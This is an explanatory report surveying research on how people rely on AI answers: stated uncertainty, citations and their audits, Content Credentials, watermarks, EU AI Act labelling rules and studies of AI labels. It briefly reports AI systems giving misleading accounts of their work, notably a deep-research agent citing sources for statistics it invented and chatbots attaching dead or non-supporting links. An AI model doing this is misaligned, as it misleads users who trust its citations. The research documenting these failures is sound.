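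The last column of each table comes from a simulation based on this second experiment. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the system's wording happened to match its internal confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with low confidence. In the simulation, matching closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in discrimination, but no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

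The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped them judge the AI better but did not make their own answers more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who doesn't know the subject may learn that an answer is doubtful and still have no better one to give.

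### "I'm not sure, but..."

Doubt is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. Most participants were given answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the Theta experiment, had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong.

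One group saw these answers with no expression of doubt. For the other two groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to a random half of the answers. The wording was either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
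| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, but not when it expressed doubt impersonally. People who worked without the AI scored 74.2%, higher than any group that had it. This is unsurprising, because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Random doubt would be much less useful with a system that is right 95% of the time, because nearly all the answers it prompted people to check would be right.

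Impersonal doubt seems to have affected only the answers that contained it, while first-person doubt seems to have made people warier of the other answers too. When the AI was wrong, people who were shown no expressions of doubt answered correctly 33.0% of the time. People in the impersonal group answered correctly 48.0% of the time when the AI's answer expressed doubt and 32.8% when it did not. In the first-person group, the figures were 52.0% and 43.6%.

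In their comments, about 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has stronger effects, though the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

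Based on this study, Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person expressions of doubt, but it warns that such measures can backfire and says designers should test them on real users. If a system's expressions of doubt did track its errors, impersonal wording might be better, because people would stay confident in the answers given without any expression of doubt.

Small changes in phrasing can strongly affect how much people rely on an answer when they have little other information. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so they are imprecise. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people agreed with about 73%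 of the answers that began with first-person doubt. Those answers also gave details and links, which may have outweighed the opening words.

### Less over-reliance without better judgement

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the reasoning questions was equally likely to be right or wrong.

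Some participants saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Others saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left implicit, so that they had to work out what the advice supported. The researchers analysed only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did she have to choose between them. These are the results for the reasoning questions:

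| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55.0% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 63.5% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57.0% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 60.5% |

In the last column, switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice both count as good decisions, and the two kinds of advice are assumed to be equally common. Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 points but reduced the use of correct advice by 14. The 14-point drop was not statistically significant on its own, but it cancelled most of the benefit.

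A warning can make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a person sees 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. She accepts 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so she makes 40 + 20 = 60 good decisions. After a warning, she accepts only 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen from 60% to 40%, but her under-reliance has risen from 20% to 40%, and she still makes 30 + 30 = 60 good decisions.

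The same caution leads to fewer good decisions if the AI is usually right. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, she would make 76 good decisions before the warning (accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones) and 60 after it (accepting 54 and rejecting 6).

The jar task shows this trade-off. When participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. These participants also spent much longer on the advice.

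Of the three interventions, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions (p = .04). Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. They compared this ratio with its value under plain advice 12 times, across the three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, so one result this strong could easily be chance. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that never changes.

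### Highlighted words and scores in newer experiments

Highlighting had a different effect in an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web. Some saw highlighted words, some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and others saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. A control group saw none of these.

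People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the control group. They accepted more right answers (88.6%, up from 82.7%), but they also accepted more wrong ones (57.3%, up from 51.7%), much as people had when they saw explanations. Perhaps highlighting a few words in red made the rest of the answer look reliable.

The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The arguments in the diagram, rather than the scores, may have caused this. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

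Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test the kind of signals that models currently produce, so they did not select ones that tracked correctness. The experiment therefore can't show whether people used good signals badly or were given poor ones. Highlighting can help when it marks something people need to act on. *When Should I Trust This?* cites research in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish tasks faster.

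The same paper reports an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on what people thought of the chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured impressions rather than reliance.

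Interviews with eight users suggest that a confidence percentage may have little effect partly because people interpret it differently. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

The figures for the models are unlikely to apply to current systems. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the 2023 version of Copilot are out of date, and even the 2026 experiment on highlighting used GPT-4o mini. Researchers also chose unusually difficult questions. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but on 85% of the larger set they came from. People who overestimate a system that is right 63% of the time might judge a better one quite accurately. Readers' tendency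 to trust longer explanations seems more likely to persist, because it does not depend on a particular model's accuracy.

### General warnings and specific ones

Notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Kıyak and colleagues showed this warning to medical students who were using ChatGPT to make diagnoses, and it did not significantly change how the students took ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues found that drawing attention to the source of AI-generated misinformation made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

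A non-significant result doesn't prove that a warning has no effect, but there is good reason to expect little benefit from one that appears under every answer. It can make people more cautious, but it doesn't show them what to check.

Cabrera and colleagues had better results when they told people where an AI system tends to fail. These descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three domains. For example, a nurse warned that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong would know which line to check. Such warnings don't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes, but someone has to test the system to find its weak points, and test it again when the model changes. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising, though the evidence is still limited.

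Drawing attention to a topic without mentioning errors can have the opposite effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Each person received three responses, two of which each broke one of the stated requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

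These participants felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it involved something the assistant had asked about. After telling the assistant how they wanted the lock installed, they may have assumed it had also dealt with the one-week deadline.

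## Linking each claim to its evidence

A nurse who knows that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong still has to look up the right dose. A citation can take her straight to a page with that dose, if the link is correct and she opens it.

### How an answer gets its links

A chatbot that cites sources usually searches the web or a set of documents for relevant pages, uses a language model to write an answer based on what it found, and attaches links to particular claims. The model may add numbered markers as it writes, or other software may look for matching pages once the answer is finished. With the second method, the linked page resembles the answer but may not be where the answer came from.

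Each step can fail. The search may return a page that has since disappeared. The model may add a detail that none of the pages contain, or produce a plausible but fake web address. The system may also attach the wrong page to a claim, or attach none. The reader then finds a dead link, a real page that does not support the claim, or no link at all.

Dead links are the easiest of these to detect automatically. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten AI systems of 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. The researchers classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented, though the true figure could be lower because the archive may have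 missed some real pages.

Rao and colleagues then let three models test their own links with a tool and correct them, which cut the share of confirmed dead links to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it. It tested only whether a page existed, not whether the page supported the claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Auditors use two measures to check whether the sources support the claims. Among claims that need a source, citation recall is the share that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

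Suppose the analyst with the pension briefing asks a chatbot about the new rule and gets five claims with five links.

| Claim | Links | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule starts on 1 April | 1 | The regulator's notice gives that date |
| It covers firms with more than 50 staff | 2 | Both pages confirm it |
| Firms must enrol new staff within 30 days | 1 | The page gives 60 days |
| Fines can reach £10,000 | 1 | A dead link |
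| Charities are exempt | 0 | Nothing to open |

The sources support two of the five claims, so recall is 40%. Three of the five links support their claims, so precision is 60%. If the developer deleted the other two links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 40%. The analyst can use precision to judge how likely a link is to support its claim, and recall to judge how much of the answer she can confirm from its links.

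Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Charities may well be exempt even though the chatbot gave no source, and a claim can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong.

### What audits have found

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) cites an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), as evidence that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations.

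The problem persists in newer systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited three leading open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. On a larger set of 50 questions, AI-Q's recall was 64.5% and its precision was 87.6%, so most of its links were good but more than a third of its claims lacked adequate support. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the citations. When people classified 50 sentences using the researchers' error categories, the automated results matched their classifications for 76%.

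In these systems, one AI agent summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a coordinating agent assembles the report. Facts and links can get lost at each handover. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the coordinator. About 70% of the coordinator's errors were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the notes had included, and the rest were claims that its material did not support. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit often cited sources for statistics it had invented, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. A report's overall quality is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its citations.

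Telling AI-Q's coordinator not to use information without citations raised recall by about five points. The standard error of each recall figure was three to four points, so some or all of that gain could be due to chance.

News audits cover the chatbots that most people use. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's summary, which has the same title, reports that 31% of more than 3,000 answers had serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Companies have since replaced the models, so the figure describes the chatbots of mid-2025.

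Audits can also be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. A reader questioned the result, and a re-examination showed that it did not hold. Software had extracted the references from PDF files, and a space lost in extraction can make a genuine identifier look invented.

### Trust in links that people don't open

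A link can help readers by making a claim easier to check. It can also mislead them by making the answer look well founded whether or not anyone has read the source. An answer that mentions "research" without a link, like many in Biswas and Lin's collections, gives the same impression without making the claim easier to check. If links raise trust through appearance alone, irrelevant links should raise it too, and researchers can test this by attaching random ones.

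In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to pages that Google returned for the answer's text, and others got citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people had to hover over it to see the web address.

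Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. People looked at a citation's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. When they looked at a random citation, the increase in trust disappeared. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations.

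People who looked at citations also trusted the answers less, but they may have looked because they already had doubts. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so it overstates how certain the result is.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports the main finding with a larger study, a randomised experiment on a representative sample of the US population. Links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented.

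Both experiments measured trust rather than reliance. In the experiment with 308 people, links did make participants less likely to accept wrong answers, but the full addresses were visible. People could learn something from an address at a glance, which they can't do with a bare number.

### Irrelevant citations and stated doubt

If people seldom look at citations, a chatbot could prompt them to by saying it is unsure. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, tested this in a pilot study with only six people. A chatbot answered obscure quiz questions, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated. Participants could click a button to see the source but could not search elsewhere.

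Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that did not. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

Sohn and colleagues also conclude that doubt reduced acceptance more when the source was unrelated. Out of 60 answers in each condition, doubt lowered the number accepted from 36 to 30 when the source was unrelated and from 38 to 34 when it matched, so the conclusion rests on a difference of two answers.

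The figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants accepted 66 of the 120 answers with unrelated sources. They opened the source for 64 answers and accepted about 10 of those, so they accepted practically all of the 56 they did not check. By the same calculation, they accepted about 62% of the unchecked answers with matching sources. The two rates should be similar, because people who haven't opened a source can't know whether it matches. The study offers some evidence that doubt prompts people to open sources, but little about how doubt and relevance combine.

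### A passage instead of a whole document

A reader who opens a link to a 15-page paper may still have to find the relevant sentence. A system can save her that search by showing the passage.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes checking less reliable. Participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third had a language model's explanation of the detail.

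People worked faster with either the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those with the article, while those with explanations accepted more of the details and missed more errors. This is consistent with the idea that evidence helps by making a real check take less effort. Readers with the paragraphs had less text to search but still had to compare it with each detail themselves, whereas the explanations gave readers a conclusion. The researchers had told the model to justify each detail, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

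Irons and colleagues suggest that the full text may be better than excerpts for complex questions. For example, a three-paragraph excerpt can confirm that a study took place in Scotland, but it may leave out a qualification that changes the study's main finding.

### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, went further and linked individual claims in an answer to individual claims in scientific papers. In their system, a language model first splits each paper into short, checkable claims, and software finds sentences in the paper that may support each one. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims in the same way. The system then looks for claims in the papers that mean the same thing as claims in the answer.

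Suppose an answer includes the claim that a Mars base could support 50 people. The user can click on the claim to see the matching claim in the paper, with its supporting text. If the paper also includes a cost estimate that the answer leaves out, the estimate appears on a red card among the omitted claims. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer includes. An ordinary citation cannot reveal an omission, because the answer has no sentence to attach it to. Colombatto and colleagues' participants overlooked this kind of error.

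The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft they had a chatbot with PaperTrail, and for the other the same chatbot with ordinary source links, which opened the original passage. The researchers asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per draft.

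| | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44, p = .015). Reliance, measured by how closely the edited text resembled the draft, did not change significantly, and neither did confidence. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use.

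Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for why people trusted the model less but edited no more:

- Learning an unfamiliar interface in a short time may have taken attention away from the editing.
- People may have distrusted the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about its mistakes.
- PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that the effects on their editing cancelled out.

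Participants' written comments support the first most strongly. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one admitted to depending on the AI more because of it. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, although it answered prepared questions instantly.

Another possible reason is that PaperTrail's detailed evidence still took a lot of work to use. PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, but not the draft that participants were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, they had to ask the chatbot about it, inspect the claims in the answer and then apply what they had learned to the draft.

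The measure of reliance is also crude. Someone who checks a sound paragraph and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it. The researchers did not assess whether the edits removed errors, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail made people's reliance more appropriate or less.

### Coloured underlines

A simpler display had the opposite effect on trust. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed stories about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. One version underlined each quote in green if the words closely matched the source, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking on a quote opened the document at the right place.

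Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on the same scale that the PaperTrail study used. The displays may have affected trust differently because they drew people's attention to different things. About 94% of the quotes were green, whereas PaperTrail listed what each answer had left out.

Xu and colleagues report that people hovered over citations six times as often in the version with underlines, and they interpret this as more verification. But 525 of the 555 hovers in that version were on the underlines, which the other version did not have. Hovers on the ordinary numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. On average, people opened sources 2.6 times with the underlines and 1.8 times without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

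The colours did direct attention to the right places. People hovered more often over each yellow or red quote than over each green one, and 79 of the 84 yellow and red quotes were wrong. The researchers did not review the green quotes. A green underline also means only that the words match, and, as the court filings showed, an accurate quotation can still fail to support the point.

### Showing the steps of a calculation

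When a chatbot calculates a figure from data, there may be no page to cite for it. Many chatbots offer the computer code instead. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* compares code with citations that open a list of the steps behind each claim.

In its second experiment, 90 people rated ten claims about visits to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One group saw the cited steps, one saw code and its output, and one saw no explanation. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

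| | Cited steps | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

The citations and the code did not differ significantly for correct claims, but the citations made wrong claims look much less accurate.

One wrong claim was that email brought in about 45% of visits by shoppers aged 45 to 70. The calculation had left out the age filter, so the figure was for shoppers of all ages. The citation opened a short list of steps in plain words, and a reader could see that no step selected an age group. People in the code group had to work out which of four blocks of code produced the figure and then notice that a line was missing. More than half of them were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The cited steps were also already open beside the claim, so nobody had to decide whether to look.

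However, the citations also marked wrong claims and the conflicting part of the steps in red, while the code had no such marks. The large difference may therefore come mostly from the red marks. In the first experiment, all ten claims were correct, so nothing was red. People still said they understood the cited steps better than the code (2.40 against 1.47 on a scale from −3 to +3), which suggests that the steps were easier to follow. But neither experiment tested whether people can find an error in the steps when it isn't marked.

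The researchers had planted the errors, so their red marks were always right. In everyday use, a second AI system would have to recalculate the figures and decide what to mark. A reader who relied on its marks instead of reading the steps herself would miss any error that the system missed.

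## Labels and signed records that say how content was made

A reader can use a citation or a list of calculation steps to check a claim. Labels and signed records show who or what made the content, and sometimes how people edited it afterwards, but not whether it is true. A chatbot can write an accurate summary of a court ruling, and a person can post a real photograph of a flood but name the wrong town.

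How an image was made can still be a clue to whether a post is true. Suppose a news feed has 1,000 posts. Of the 100 with AI-generated images, 60 make false claims, and of the 900 with photographs, 90 do. If the platform labels every AI image, a reader has good reason to doubt the labelled posts. But if she rejects all of them and believes the rest, she accepts 90 false posts and rejects 40 true ones. She judges 870 posts correctly, compared with 850 for a reader who believes every post.

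### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They follow an open technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A photographer whose camera and editing software both support the standard would produce a record in four steps:

1. The camera writes a record of facts such as the device, the time and that a camera captured the image. An AI image generator would record instead that it generated the image.
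2. The camera computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, so the record fits only that exact image.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
4. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing software adds the crop to the history, computes a new hash and signs again.

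A viewer's software then checks that the signature is valid, that it comes from a signer the software trusts, and that the file's hash matches the one in the record. If someone retouches the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hashes differ and the software reports a problem.

None of these checks covers the caption, so the flood photograph passes all three with a caption that names the wrong town. The signature also shows only who vouches for the record, and a signer can vouch for something untrue.

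The record is easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot removes it, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it from shared files. Countless older pictures never had a record either, so a missing one is not evidence of forgery. The system is better at showing that a picture is genuine than at exposing a fake, because honest photographers have a reason to keep their records and forgers have a reason to delete theirs. YouTube uses it to identify genuine footage, displaying "Captured with a camera" on videos whose records confirm it.

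### Watermarks and visible labels

A watermark is part of the content instead of an attachment to it. In an image, it is a set of pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can find, so it can survive a screenshot. In text, software can steer the model's choice among likely words into a pattern that a detector can test for. A watermark usually carries less information than a signed record, often just that a particular company's system generated the content.

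Companies are adopting both. Google supports C2PA and has its own watermark, SynthID, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic says readers will be unable to tell its watermarked text from other text, and that it plans to offer a detection tool.

Someone who doesn't run a detector learns nothing from an invisible mark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat.

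Visible labels are words or icons that anyone can see. Platforms usually add them automatically to content made with their own tools, and some also read C2PA records, but they mostly depend on users to declare AI-generated content, which people who want to deceive others have no reason to do. Platforms also label some content by mistake. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that their pictures had been wrongly flagged.

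### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers both hidden marks and visible labels. It gives some duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, the organisations that use them. The table is based on the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

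| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated or altered content | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
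| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

All of these duties now apply. The European Union's 2026 amendment gave providers four extra months to mark the output of systems already on the market, and that period ended on 2 December. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems for longer, to December 2027 and August 2028.

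Standard editing, such as spelling correction, is exempt from marking. Text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if it has had human review or is under editorial control. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. In such cases a missing label implies that somebody checked the text, but a review can involve very little, as LoDuca's proofreading in *Mata* showed.

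A company that breaks the EU AI Act's content-marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Common technical standards for the marks are still being prepared, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

In the meantime, companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It covers marking by providers and labelling by deployers, and includes an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but under the amendment, the code does not create a legal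 presumption that the company complies.

### How people read a signed record

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested signed records on 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how much they trusted each image or video in a mock social media feed and how accurate its claim seemed. They then rated the same feed with C2PA-style records available.

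The records mostly lowered trust in deceptive items, especially composites, which combine material from two or more sources. This moved people's judgements towards the truth, but the records also made people doubt some honest items.

Trust and perceived accuracy fell for items with an incomplete or invalid record, compared with similar items whose records showed no such problem. A genuine picture can have an incomplete record just because someone edited it in old software. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. Changing the icons and wording had no detectable effect.

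Everyone rated the feed first without the records and then with them, so some changes in their ratings may come from being asked twice. This is less of a concern for the comparison between intact and faulty records.

### Whether true content loses credibility

Plain labels have been tested in larger studies. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Half were the human originals, and half were versions ChatGPT had written from the same articles. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated their willingness to share them.

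One group saw no labels. Three others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the AI headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. A fifth group saw the label "false" on the false headlines.

The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, regardless of whether the headline was true or who had written it. The "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". The AI label also didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones.

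The second experiment helps to explain the drop. Participants rated the labelled headlines lower if they were given no definition of the label, or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. They did not do so if they were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. When the label isn't defined, people apparently assume that no human was involved.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Each read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of its range, and made people less interested in learning more. It did not significantly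 change their support for the policy.

Gallegos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). A reader may thus rate a labelled article as slightly less accurate and still be just as persuaded by it. This limits both the harm that labels do to honest AI-written content and the protection they offer against propaganda.

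The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. Wang and colleagues ran their survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Participants who first read a short explanation of the technology reacted less to the label.

The effect of labels also varies with the material. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 students at a school in Henan, China, and found that a simple label lowered trust in news posts but raised it for replies from AI bots. That result is tentative because each group had only about 20 students.

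There is strong evidence that an AI label slightly reduces the credibility of true news, because large preregistered experiments have had consistent results. The drop is about three or four points out of 100.

### Whether unlabelled content gains credibility

Labels could also mislead people about unlabeled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested for both distortions with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

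The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

| Post | Correct judgements when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

The benefit in the first row was modest. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. The second row shows the same loss of credibility that Altay and Gilardi found.

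The third row shows the new distortion. People who saw labels on AI images believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. They did not believe more of the true claims that came with human-made images, which counts against the explanation that they took a missing label as a sign that the platform had found nothing wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer another explanation, that labels direct people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as real photographs used out of context.

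Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People who saw the labels scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.47 in the control group, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .046).

The design could hardly have produced an improvement, because claims with AI images were true exactly half the time and a correct label therefore carried no information about truth. In a feed like the invented one above, where most posts with AI images are false, the same habit of doubting labelled posts would help a little. It is unclear how often real posts with AI images are false. The researchers found too few true ones and had to write captions for them, but they searched fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods.

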